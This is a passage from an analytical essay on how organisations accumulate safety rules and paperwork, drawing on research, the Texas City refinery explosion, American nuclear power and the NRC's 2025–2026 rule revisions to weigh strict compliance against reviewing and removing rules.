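| Pure: invalid | Incorrect | A company judges its risk of deaths by its overall injury rate |
| | Obsolete | New staff still get training for tasks the job no longer includes |

The classification is useful for deciding what to do about a particular form or meeting. It doesn't show how common each type is, because Raheemy and colleagues chose their sites and experts for variety. They also recorded which activities people in the industry consider low in value, but did not measure whether any activity prevented injuries. They say more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes serious injuries, and they don't claim that removing it would reduce them. They argue that pointless forms take time away from planning and checking the most dangerous jobs.

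Workers can misjudge which safety work is useless, because a check against a rare accident finds nothing almost every time and so can look like clutter to the person doing it. A fitter who tests the wheel nuts on a thousand buses without finding a loose one might well call the test a waste of time, and the depot would discover the mistake only when a bus had a loose nut. Workers are better placed to spot clutter when the value of the task doesn't depend on rare events, as with a meeting that repeats the previous one.

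### How companies come to write too many rules for themselves

Much of the excess comes from inside companies. Provan, citing a 2014 report by the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics, says companies impose about two-thirds of their requirements on themselves. Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, in *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020), investigated why this happens even where governments have deliberately left the details open.

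Norwegian fish farms and coastal cargo ships must have a safety management system, but each company decides what it should contain. The authorities check that it exists and works. In 2017, researchers interviewed 35 people at salmon-farming companies and 10 ship's officers. Many described systems that had grown far beyond what they needed. When one ship got its first official system, 23 binders replaced a few simple sheets, although the crew later cut them down. Shipping companies often bought ready-made systems from consultants, some written for large offshore vessels that do quite different work.

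Størkersen and colleagues give three reasons why companies add procedures even without an accident. Auditors can't easily inspect a sailor's skill, so companies turn practical work into documents that auditors can read. Managers also want protection from blame. One fish-farm manager said that if something went wrong in a task without a written procedure, "one gets hung". And when an auditor finds a fault, adding a procedure is a fairly easy way to close the case.

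One chief officer described having to plan the day to comply with everything, which was "close to impossible, in many cases". This is rare direct testimony, but it comes from one person, who did not say which rules caused the difficulty.

The researchers acknowledge that their material is skewed, because they left interviewees' good experiences with safety management out of this article. Even in the negative material, one fish-farm manager defended the company's stricter internal rules as best for its workers. Another fish-farm company had a simple system that its employees liked, which suggests that a company can satisfy the regulations without 23 binders.

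"Deregulation" is also only partly accurate, because safety management systems became compulsory for fish farms in 1996 and for these ships a few years later, which gave companies a new, loosely worded duty. The study did not compare these companies with others under detailed state rules, so it can't show which group would have ended up with more paperwork. It does give some reason to doubt that broad goals will keep rulebooks short, because these companies wrote detailed rules of their own to meet the state's broad goals.

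Similar arguments come from outside Norway. Dekker, in *Safety after neoliberalism*, links bureaucratic overreach in safety management to decades of privatisation and deregulation. Hamilton-Hart, in *From sensible to stupid*, uses the term "blue tape" for obligations that businesses and private standards bodies create. She points out that a law requiring companies to minimise risk sets no point at which they have done enough. Worried companies ask outside experts where to stop, and the experts make their living from standards, audits and certificates.

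### Whether rulebooks grow for ever

If adding rules is always easier than removing them, a rulebook should keep growing. Schulz (1998), in *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, used records of rule-making at a large American research university to test the stronger idea that rules lead to more rules. He found that the more rules the university had, the more slowly it produced new ones. His explanation is that existing rules settle a growing share of problems, so staff meet fewer new situations that seem to call for a rule.

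This is good evidence against runaway growth, but a rulebook can keep growing while new rules become rarer. Suppose that the number of new rules a year is inversely proportional to the number $R$ already in force, and that nobody deletes any. (The formula and numbers are invented, and Schulz's own model may differ.) Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{c}{R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(t) = \sqrt{R_0^2 + 2ct}$$

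An organisation that starts with 100 rules and initially adds 10 a year has $c = 1000$. Fifty years later it adds only about three a year, but its staff have about 332 rules to follow, more than three times as many as at the start. The total levels off only if the organisation stops adding rules or deletes them as fast as it adds them.

Schulz's explanation may also fit safety rules less well than university rules, because it depends on people accepting that an existing rule has dealt with the problem. After an accident, managers may add a rule even though an old one already covered the case, as the field leader on the construction site complained.

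Counting new rules can also miss growth. *Weber and legal rule evolution* traces a regional water law over 90 years and finds that most of its expansion came from revisions to existing sections. But the law ended with fewer sections and less text than it began with, because long periods of gradual growth alternated with sudden collapses. It wasn't a safety law, and the people who cut it back did not have to fear being blamed for the next accident, but it is a clear exception to the idea that rules only accumulate. The Griffith researchers' case for a ratchet rests mainly on what people told them and what they saw in organisations. A count of safety rules added and removed over several decades would test it better.

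### The disagreement with Amalberti

Both sides agree that organisations add rules more readily than they remove them, and Størkersen and colleagues cite Amalberti on this point. The two sides disagree about where it happens. Amalberti expects it only in very safe industries, and construction is far from being one. Lim and colleagues report that construction employs 9 per cent of Australian workers but accounted for 23 per cent of deaths at work in 2023, which makes its death rate about three times that of all other industries combined. Yet the 18 people they interviewed, including contractors, regulators and union representatives, described the same kinds of excess that Amalberti sees in aviation.

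An industry doesn't need to be ultra-safe to accumulate clutter, since construction has done so. Amalberti could still be right that clutter is worse in aviation, or that rules there stop helping altogether. Neither Lim and colleagues nor Raheemy and colleagues compared construction with a safer industry, so their findings can't settle either point.

The two explanations may be closer than they look, because a single company can have few fatal accidents even in a dangerous industry. Suppose a builder employs 2,000 people and one worker in 20,000 dies each year (these numbers are also invented). The company has one death every ten years on average. If a new rule halved that rate, the company would need about 240 years of records before the change and another 240 after it to detect the effect, by the same test that required 152 years for the airlines. A national industry with a million such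 workers would need only about six months on each side. The builder's managers, like Amalberti's aviation regulators, therefore cannot tell from their own accident records whether a rule works, and they have the same reasons to add a rule and leave the old ones alone.

A dangerous industry could pool its records to find out which rules work, but it rarely does. Raheemy and colleagues note that hardly any safety practices have been rigorously evaluated, and Lim and colleagues say that the effects of removing practices that look like clutter have hardly been evaluated either.

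The advice differs too. Amalberti would expect work at construction's level of risk to become safer through tighter limits on what people may do, while the clutter researchers would start by looking for wasted effort. A building company could follow both by dropping the second and third morning meetings and using the time to enforce its rules on working at height.

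## The case for detailed rules and strict compliance

When a company drops its pointless meetings, defenders of detailed rules still want it to enforce the remaining rules strictly, because they believe workers can't judge rare dangers for themselves. Amalberti agrees about most industries, since his first three barriers all require tighter limits on what people may do.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that companies should turn their risk assessments into rules for front-line staff wherever they can. Many companies now prefer risk management to fixed rules. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and choose precautions to match. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), Hopkins treats the two approaches as complementary, but he points out that a risk estimate gives very little guidance to a worker operating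 a valve, who needs a limit such as a maximum level or temperature.

### What experience cannot teach

A fitter at the bus depot checks four wheel changes a shift, or about 800 a year. Suppose that skipping the check leads to a lost wheel once in 400,000 times. (This number is invented.) A fitter who skips every check for 30 years skips 24,000 of them, and the chance of never losing a wheel is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{400{,}000}\right)^{24{,}000} \approx e^{-0.06} \approx 0.94$$

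Of every hundred fitters who did this, about 94 would retire without ever losing a wheel, convinced that the check was pointless. Yet a bus company with 500 such fitters would lose a wheel about once a year. The company can learn from those accidents and write down the lesson, so a new fitter can follow it without having seen a wheel come off.

The first step of Amalberti's argument can also support strict compliance. If accidents are too rare for a regulator to tell whether a rule works, they are also too rare for a worker to tell whether a shortcut is safe. Defenders of detailed rules can add that a rule doesn't have to be based on accident counts. For example, an engineer can calculate how much liquid a tank will hold without waiting for one to overflow.

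There is some field evidence that workers misjudge such risks. In *Catching them at it*, a study of road-maintenance crews, Iszatt-White (2007) describes risks that the crews underestimated because the harm came late or was uncertain. But Iszatt-White also discusses major risks that even the best working practice could not control, and concludes that crews need to be alert as well as compliant.

### Pressure, coordination and inspection

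A definite limit also gives workers something to point to when a manager wants the job finished. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, credit Hopkins with the idea that rules are a barrier against constant pressure to do more and riskier work. They cite earlier focus groups in which workers said a specific procedure made it easier to justify stopping.

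Their own fieldwork is less encouraging. One of them spent three months at a water utility and rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, but rarely because of a procedure. If one crew thought a procedure was impossible to follow, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so handing over the job would not make anyone safer. A rule can protect workers from pressure only if they can do the job while following it.

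Rules also make colleagues predictable. A fitter who crawls under a bus relies on someone else having locked the controls in the standard way, without needing to know who. An auditor who has never repaired a bus can compare a tyre reading with the permitted minimum, but can't check an instruction to "drive safely" in the same way. The drawback is that people end up writing procedures for auditors, as on the Norwegian fish farms.

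Hopkins thinks managers need fixed rules too, including for decisions about design and investment, though he concedes that this is more controversial. A manager choosing where to put a building has time to study the risk, unlike an operator in the middle of a job. But the manager also has time to find reasons for a cheaper or more convenient option.

### The demand for evidence of results

People who want fewer rules have to show that their approach prevents accidents, and Dominic Cooper, a safety consultant, thinks they have failed. In *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), he criticises several newer schools that he groups as the "New View". They include Safety-II, which studies why work usually goes well, and Dekker's Safety Differently, which blames bureaucracy and compliance for stalled progress in reducing accidents. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that any of these schools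 reduces injuries. He also argues that they have no practical methods of their own, so their supporters have to use traditional ones when they deal with a hazard.

Part of Cooper's case concerns the Australian construction industry, which began using "positive performance indicators" in the 1990s. These measure what a company does for safety, such as the steps it takes to manage hazards. Cooper reports that reliable links between these indicators and injuries are rare. That is awkward for a school that wants companies to measure what goes right. It is also awkward for defenders of paperwork, because Rae and Provan would expect the same result if safety work often does little to make jobs safer.

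Cooper's calculation about workplace deaths does not support his conclusion that attention to failures works. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries on the job. He calculates that if only 99.9 per cent had stayed unharmed, as many as 125,000 could have died. But the newer schools do not propose accepting 99.9 per cent, and the calculation does not compare workplaces that used different methods.

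Cooper's main criticism is still a good reason not to scrap working controls because of a theory alone, but it does not show that long rulebooks work. Raheemy and colleagues' complaint about the lack of rigorous evaluation applies to traditional practices too. The method Cooper calls proven is behaviour management, in which colleagues observe one another's work and the company corrects both the habits and the conditions behind them, so evidence for it does not support longer rulebooks.

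### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Defenders of detailed rules can point to better results in at least one industry, American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling, and part of the core melted. According to industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009, the accident affected virtually every aspect of safety and operation at American nuclear plants, including training, procedures and regulation. Nine months after the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* explains that INPO accredits training, inspects plants, circulates lessons from incidents and aims for standards above those the regulator requires.

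The companies had a strong reason to put pressure on one another. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. The commission observed that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. Nuclear companies also needed the government's permission to operate, so an accident at one company's plant threatened the others.

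Plants became much more reliable. The industry's capability factor, the share of its maximum energy that a plant is able to supply, rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 81.6 per cent, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory. Automatic emergency shutdowns had once averaged 7.3 per plant for every 7,000 hours of operation, about a year's running. In 2014 the fleet of about 100 reactors had 59 unplanned shutdowns, or roughly 0.6 each, Power Magazine reports. The 2014 count includes shutdowns that operators started by hand, so the automatic ones fell even further.

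Fewer shutdowns are a sign of better safety as well as better business. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. Its statistical analysis found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island.

Reactor output rose too. Gallier (2020) recalls in *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* that a reactor was considered excellent in the early 1980s if it produced more than 70 per cent of its maximum output. The median is now about 91 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, and 94 reactors generate more electricity than 104 did in the early 2000s.

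The nuclear figures show that a rule can save time as well as use it, which the bus depot example left out. If an hour's check prevents a shutdown of several days, it saves the plant far more time than it takes. A fair version of the depot's sum would subtract the time each rule saves by preventing breakdowns, although those savings may come months later and the fitter still has to find the six minutes tonight.

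It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the rules, because a good deal else changed:

- The fleet grew from 43 reactors in the late 1970s to 104 by about 2000, according to the survey in Nuclear News' *U.S. Nuclear Capacity Factors* (2019), so many of the plants in the later figures were new.
- In the 1980s companies made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of faults would damage a reactor's core.
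- Public utilities later sold about half the reactors to independent power companies, which could earn more by running them well.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors before and after these sales with unsold reactors, and found that safety improved at the ones sold. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect. The sales also came too late to explain most of the industry's improvement. The median sale was in 2001, according to Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics (2014), but Blake (2016), in *U.S. capacity factors*, reports that performance had improved steadily for the 20 years before the start of the century.

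That leaves new rules, better training, newer plants and INPO's inspections, which all arrived at around the same time. Much of the praise for INPO comes from the industry that founded it. INPO also judges plants against performance objectives, which are closer to goals than to detailed instructions. The nuclear case therefore supports strict inspection by knowledgeable outsiders at least as well as it supports a long rulebook. It does show that an industry can take on many new requirements and increase its output.

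### The start-up at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes a start-up in which staff skipped one written requirement after another.

The crew were restarting a 52-metre tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons. The written procedure required them to fill the bottom until a gauge read 50 per cent, about two metres up, and then to set the outlet valve to automatic so that liquid could flow out. The gauge could not measure levels above about 2.7 metres. The night operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent and did not record which steps were complete.

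In the morning another operator took over with little idea of what the night shift had done. After a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full, the operator closed the outlet valve, and the crew pumped liquid in for about three hours while almost none came out. The gauge was badly calibrated and showed the level falling. When it read 2.4 metres, the liquid had reached 48 metres. The tower overflowed through its safety valves into a vent stack, liquid shot out of the top of the stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour.

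All the dead were contract workers in or near trailers beside the unit, and none of them was needed for the start-up. BP's rules required managers to hold a safety review before restarting a unit after major maintenance, and to confirm that all nonessential people had left the area. The refinery had held these reviews for two years, but the coordinator for this area didn't know that the requirement applied, so nobody held one. This is the best evidence from Texas City for defenders of strict compliance, because the refinery was able to do the review, and the trailers would have been empty if managers had done it properly.

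The position of the trailers supports what Hopkins says about managers. BP had a general rule on how far such buildings should stand from the vent, but let a local team override it by doing its own risk assessment. The team did not understand the assessment method, and BP put trailers as close as 37 metres to the vent.

Operators had often overfilled the tower before. The Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and only one start-up kept both the level within that range and the pressure within its alarm limit. Operators ran the level high because it tended to swing sharply, and if it fell too low, the loss of flow could damage a furnace. They had dealt with that danger many times, whereas 14 earlier start-ups had gone past the top of the gauge without an explosion.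 Like the fitter who skips the wheel-nut check, they had come to believe from experience that the shortcut was safe.

### Telling an ignored rule from an impossible one

BP concluded that its staff had failed to follow the procedure. *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) reports this as an interim finding, and BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* lists steps that the crew omitted and notes that supervisors did not check them. A critic of thick rulebooks would reply that when 18 of 19 start-ups go outside the limits, the fault may lie in the procedure. The Chemical Safety Board leans toward this view. It found that managers had certified the procedure as up to date every year although it was not, and that it didn't tell operators how to handle the swings in level. The Board uses Reason's term "necessary violations" for departures from it that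 people have to make to get the work done.

Busby and Iszatt-White, in *Rationalizing Violation*, describe a literature sharply divided between researchers who see rule-breaking as dangerous disorder and those who see it as a reasonable way of getting by. Officials tend to take the first view after an accident. Mascini (2005) calls demands for more inspections and heavier penalties an almost automatic response.

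Managers at Texas City had already tried to enforce discipline in 2004, after a company audit found that rule-breaking was widely tolerated. They introduced punishments for deliberate breaches and spoke of a "culture of discipline". The campaign concentrated on individual safety, such as when working at heights, and the refinery reported its best injury rate ever, but nobody corrected the start-up procedure. Stricter enforcement of that procedure would not have stopped the level from swinging, though a defender of strict compliance can fairly say that managers enforced the wrong rules.

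The reasons people give for a violation can help show whether they could have followed the rule. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) lists four main reasons. Workers may expect to have to bend the rules to get the job done, lack time because of poor planning, feel skilled enough to do without the procedure, or see a chance to save effort. The first two suggest that the rule was hard to follow, and the last two suggest that workers could have followed it. But people who have just had an accident may not give the true reason, so an investigator needs other evidence.

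Signatures don't show whether a crew can follow the rules. At Texas City, a supervisor signed that all the control valves worked after hearing that one did not. An investigator can compare the forms with instrument data, as the Chemical Safety Board did, and then add up the minutes that the rules required. The investigator can also examine jobs that ended well. If one crew managed to comply, the investigator can find out whether it had more time, better equipment or an easier job. Even if every crew breaks a rule, that doesn't prove the rule is impossible to follow, because it may only be tiresome. The most direct test is to have a competent crew follow the text exactly, on a simulator if necessary, and see whether they can finish.

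Applied to Texas City, these tests give different answers for different rules.

| Rule | What happened | Could staff have followed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tower to 50 per cent on the gauge | 15 of 19 start-ups went above the gauge's range | Doubtful, because the level swung and a low level could damage the furnace |
| Hold a safety review before start-up | The coordinator did not know it applied | Yes, the refinery had held such reviews for two years |
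| Have experienced help available | The supervisor left for a family emergency, and two experienced technicians were working on another unit | Yes, by recalling a technician or waiting |
| Make sure staffing is adequate | A trainee initialled the step on a supervisor's orders | Unclear, because the procedure did not define "adequate" |
| Test all alarms and instruments | A supervisor said there was no time, then initialled the tests as done | Only with a later start |

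Another difficulty with the staffing rule was that, by BP's own assessment, the control-room operator's routine work on three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. That left an hour and a half for a start-up that needed constant attention.

The alarm tests are the hardest to classify. The technicians could not finish them before the start-up that supervisors had scheduled, so full compliance was impossible that night. But the rule was good, and one of the alarms that should have warned of the rising liquid never sounded. An investigator who found only that the technicians ran out of time might recommend fewer tests, but the refinery needed to delay the start-up.

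## The case for reviewing and removing rules

Somebody needed to watch a few start-ups at Texas City, compare them with the outdated start-up procedure and rewrite it. Stricter enforcement would not have corrected the procedure, and deleting it would have left the crew without the written limits they need when restarting a refinery tower. Hale and Borys propose a method for making such revisions routinely. They accept that dangerous work needs rules, but they want organisations to keep those rules "alive and up to date" by discussing them regularly with the people who use them.

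### Two models of what a rule is for

Their method draws on two views of rules that Dekker contrasted in 2003. In the top-down model, experts work out the safest way to do a job and write it down. Workers recognise a situation and apply the matching instruction. The organisation becomes safer by teaching people the procedures and making sure they follow them. Hale and Borys add that managers who think this way see rules as fixed limits on workers' choices, and violations as bad behaviour to suppress.

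In the bottom-up model, a written procedure is one of several things a skilled person uses to do a job safely. Its author could not foresee every circumstance, so the worker has to judge when it fits and how to adapt it. Dekker's example is the checklist airline pilots use before landing. Most of the items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels, and a computer could do them in a fixed order. No airliner had fully automated the list when he wrote, because landing approaches differ in timing and workload, and pilots have to fit the items around their other tasks.

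Dekker prefers the bottom-up model. He points out that although investigators keep finding departures from procedure before accidents, departures may be just as common before safe outcomes. Crews on American aircraft carriers learned to operate heavier and more capable aircraft with almost nothing written down, and carriers have a remarkable safety record. In the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed a standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere. These cases show that following procedures is neither always necessary nor always safe. They are weaker evidence that ordinary workplaces should allow more freedom, because a carrier's crew can practise together at sea for months, unlike the fitters at a bus depot.

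Adapting a rule can go wrong too. In 1998 the pilots of an airliner smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel, but the captain insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Dekker uses the crash to illustrate a double bind. People who stick to a procedure that no longer fits may cause a disaster and get blamed for inflexibility, but if they depart from it and guess wrong, they get blamed for the violation. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the fire would have made a safe landing impossible even if the crew had headed straight for Halifax, so the crash doesn't show that following the checklists caused any deaths.

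According to Dekker, stricter enforcement makes people wait for more evidence before they adapt a procedure, and in an emergency they may not have time to wait. Giving them more freedom without more training leads to more failed improvisation. He recommends that organisations find out why practice differs from the procedures and teach people to judge when to adapt, though he concedes that nobody is sure how to teach this. He mentions the idea of "controlled shedding", in which an airline decides in advance which tasks its pilots should drop first when they have too much to do.

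Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, in *The fog of work*, summarise the strengths and weaknesses that Hale and Borys found in each model:

| | Top-down model | Bottom-up model |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Rules and penalties are explicit; good for novices and for a few rules that nobody may break | Copes better with ambiguous and changing conditions; uses workers' experience |
| Weaknesses | Copes badly with unusual cases; can lead to a culture of blame; gives workers little say | Hard to audit; difficult for novices; undervalues the organisation's part in managing rules |

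Hartley and colleagues also studied hospitals, building sites and delivery firms, and found both models in use at once. Delivery drivers had formal training in lifting, but whether they asked for help with a heavy object depended on how close and how busy a colleague was. The top-down model was more common where conditions were controlled. A depot could reasonably use both. It could have a strict rule about locking the controls before anyone goes under a bus, and give fitters more freedom to choose the order of their other jobs.

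### The rule-management cycle

Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, set out the method as a cycle of nine steps:

1. Monitor how people use the rules, and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate whether each rule works, including the errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce the good rules.
4. Carry out the rules and deal with exceptions.
5. Redesign or scrap bad or superfluous rules.
6. Study how people do the work and what could go wrong, and decide which precautions need a rule.
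7. Write the rule.
8. Test and approve it, and store it where the organisation can find it again.
9. Tell people about it, and train them to use and adapt it.

An existing rule enters at step 1. If the evaluation finds the rule good, managers enforce it and keep monitoring. If it is bad, they go on to step 5, and any replacement must pass the remaining steps before anyone uses it. Workers report exceptions to their supervisor, who takes them to the technical, safety and legal specialists. Hale and Borys want the people who follow a rule to help evaluate and rewrite it, especially if they are professionals such as doctors or pilots.

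The wheel-nut check at the bus depot is an example, again with invented details. A supervisor spends a few nights in the workshop and notices that second fitters often sign the form without picking up the torque wrench. They say they have no time. They also mention an exception that the safety manager had not thought of. Only one fitter works on Sundays, so a colleague signs the form on Monday, after the bus has been out all day. The supervisor reports both problems. The safety manager adds up the minutes, finds that the seven rules take 464 minutes when a shift is only 450, and concludes that enforcement alone will not help.

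The safety manager then goes back to the accident. A fitter had left halfway through a wheel change and forgotten the last nuts. Either a second fitter with a wrench or a wrench that counts the nuts as the first fitter tightens them can catch that mistake. The fitters suggest that a colleague read the count, which takes one minute instead of six, and that the driver read it on Sundays. This brings the shift down to 444 minutes.

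Before approving the change, the depot tests it on a parked bus. The supervisor leaves one nut loose in each of 20 wheel changes, and the wrench's count is too low every time. The depot cancels the old rule, removes its forms from the workshop, and records which accident the new rule is meant to prevent. Fitters and drivers learn how to read the display and what to do if the battery is flat. A fitter could still get a full count by tightening the same nut twice, so the supervisor now has to watch for that.

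Some rules need no replacement. Provan found drivers filling in a journey form after their company had installed tracking equipment. That form could have been removed at step 5.

Reviewing rules also takes time. If the depot has 600 rules and reviews each one every five years, it must review 120 a year. At ten hours each, that is 1,200 hours, or most of one person's working year, and some of those hours have to come from the fitters, who were already short of time. Hale and Borys proposed the cycle in 2013 for field testing, so its logic is better established than its effect on accidents.

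The evidence is better on what happens without such a cycle. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron about what made their jobs difficult. They collected 33 situations, and in nearly all of them following the rules got in the way of safety, training or productivity. The squadron had found a workaround for 22. In one harmless case, staff condensed the paperwork for using land in exercises, which took at least two weeks, onto a single page. But 12 of the workarounds broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of those 12. The researchers found only one workaround that anyone had tested for new risks and only one that the squadron had shared with other units. They rated four as making the work safer and four as making it slightly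 riskier. They had picked this squadron because it seemed good at improvising, so other units may have fewer workarounds. Still, because some of this squadron's workarounds were hidden, the air force was losing information it would need to correct its rules.

A company can't scrap a rule that the government imposes, though it can look for an interpretation that the inspector will accept or lobby for a change. Hale and colleagues describe a Dutch attempt to deal with this. Employers, unions and professional bodies write catalogues of good practice for their own industry, inspectors approve and enforce them, and the government repeals its own detailed regulations. This doesn't reduce the number of detailed rules, but the people who write them are closer to those who know when they don't fit. Small firms may not welcome the change, since they often ask for clear instructions so that they don't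 have to work out their own.

### Expiry dates, one-in-one-out limits and the backfit rule

Governments have often promised to clear out old rules in one go. Hale and colleagues report that two British reviews, in 2010 and 2011, mostly proposed repealing old, forgotten regulations, so they did little to reduce the burden. In the United States, the volume of federal regulation had grown under every president despite repeated commitments to cut it. Some governments have therefore tried permanent limits on regulation that apply even when no one is keen to review the rules.

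One way to limit the build-up of rules is to give them expiry dates, after which they lapse unless somebody renews them. An organisation can set the date when it writes a rule, as Amazon did with a 90-day measure after software failures, or add one to an old rule. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025), a presidential order of April 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, and three other bodies to put expiry dates of no more than five years on certain regulations. The NRC proposed dates for several that it considered obsolete, including a rule adopted in 2009, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to make designers of new reactors assess the impact of a large airliner. No airliner has hit a reactor, which could mean that the rule is unnecessary or only that such attacks are rare.

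Expiry dates force officials to decide whether to keep a rule, but do not supply the evidence for that decision. Officials with hundreds of rules about to expire may renew them all without reviewing each one, or let a useful one lapse because nobody had time to review it.

A one-in-one-out limit requires an organisation to remove a rule whenever it adds one. Britain adopted such a policy for business regulation in 2011, measuring rules by their cost. A presidential order of January 2025 requires American agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal for each new one. If the depot had limited the number of rules, it could have added the battery inspection, which takes 20 minutes a shift, and dropped a rule about where to hang the keys. The fitter would still have run out of time. A limit on the minutes that rules take would work better, but it could force out a useful rule if the depot had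 no useless ones left. It would also give managers a reason to keep a few pointless rules to trade in later.

The NRC's backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, restricts new requirements but doesn't make the NRC remove old ones. Backfitting means making an existing plant change its equipment, design, procedures or organisation because of a new or reinterpreted requirement. The NRC must normally show first that the change would substantially increase protection and that the gain justifies the cost. It can skip this test if a plant is breaking an existing requirement, or if the change is needed for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety the law requires regardless of cost.

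Suppose a change would reduce the chance of a severe accident at one plant from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 25,000. The plant will run for another 30 years, and an accident would do 10 billion dollars' worth of damage. (These numbers are invented.) The expected benefit in dollars is

$$\left(\frac{1}{20{,}000}-\frac{1}{25{,}000}\right)\times 30\times 10^{10} = 3\times 10^{6}$$

The change would pass the cost part of the test if it cost 2 million dollars and fail if it cost 5 million. Engineers can estimate the probabilities from how often pumps, valves and people fail, so the regulator does not have to wait 150 years for accident records. But if the true reduction in risk were a tenth of the estimate, the benefit would be only 300,000 dollars.

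The NRC used both the test and its exception after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. It ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power and treated this as a matter of adequate protection. In 2015 it decided against requiring filters on the vents of some older reactors, after its staff found the gain in safety would not be substantial.

A test like this can't by itself keep a rulebook from becoming impossible to follow, because it applies to each addition separately. The wheel-nut check and the battery inspection might both have passed. The NRC does give some attention to the total, and one of its rules, from October 2026, has sections on both backfitting and the cumulative effects of regulation.

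### The rewriting of American nuclear rules

The NRC is now revising its rules on a much larger scale. President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose the changes and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them.

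In March 2026 officials still expected to finish on time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By 1 September the schedule had slipped, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 14 final rules planned for January to March 2027, including the main ones on reactor licensing, security and radiation. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as expecting the work to continue "well into next year".

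The NRC has completed several smaller rules. In October 2026 it finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The change lets companies support a licence application with test data from government demonstration reactors, which gives them another way to meet the requirements but leaves those requirements in place. In November the NRC announced that it would limit its independent committee of safety advisers to novel designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

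The NRC says the revision is meant to speed up licensing. It wants to approve new reactors within 18 months, a process that has previously taken several years. In an NRC press release about the main licensing proposal, Nieh said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed up the safe deployment of reactors. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would also apply to existing plants. They could shorten some of those plants' rulebooks. But faster approvals would not show that plant staff can follow their procedures, or that the NRC removed the right rules.

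Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the president's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring it to submit changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC would not approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline.

### The risk of removing the wrong rule

The main objection to removing rules is that where accidents are rare, nobody can tell from the records which rules are useless. Amalberti's call for simplification faces the same objection. And if an accident follows a removal, investigators can easily find out who cancelled the rule.

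In a current example, ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to drop a 50-year-old principle that radiation doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. A plant can calculate what following the principle costs, but any cancers it prevents are much harder to count because nobody could tell them apart from the many that have other causes.

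Supporters of review can reply that many decisions do not require accident records. A reviewer can see that two rules contradict each other, that a form duplicates a tracking system, or that a machine named in a procedure left the site years ago. A reviewer can also test what a rule is supposed to do, as the depot did with its loose nuts. But such a test covers only the dangers somebody thought of. The second fitter might also have noticed a cracked wheel, which a wrench that counts nuts would not detect. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking workers what else they use a check for, and by removing the rule in one place first.

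Keeping every rule also has risks. At the depot, a fitter was already skipping 14 minutes of safety work each shift, which could mean seven battery inspections or three of the four wheel-nut checks. The fitter made that choice at night, under pressure, and left no record. A reviewer who removes a rule may choose badly too, but can compare the options, ask the fitters and reverse the decision later. This argument applies only where the rulebook is impossible to follow. If staff have time for every rule, keeping a doubtful one is much less risky.

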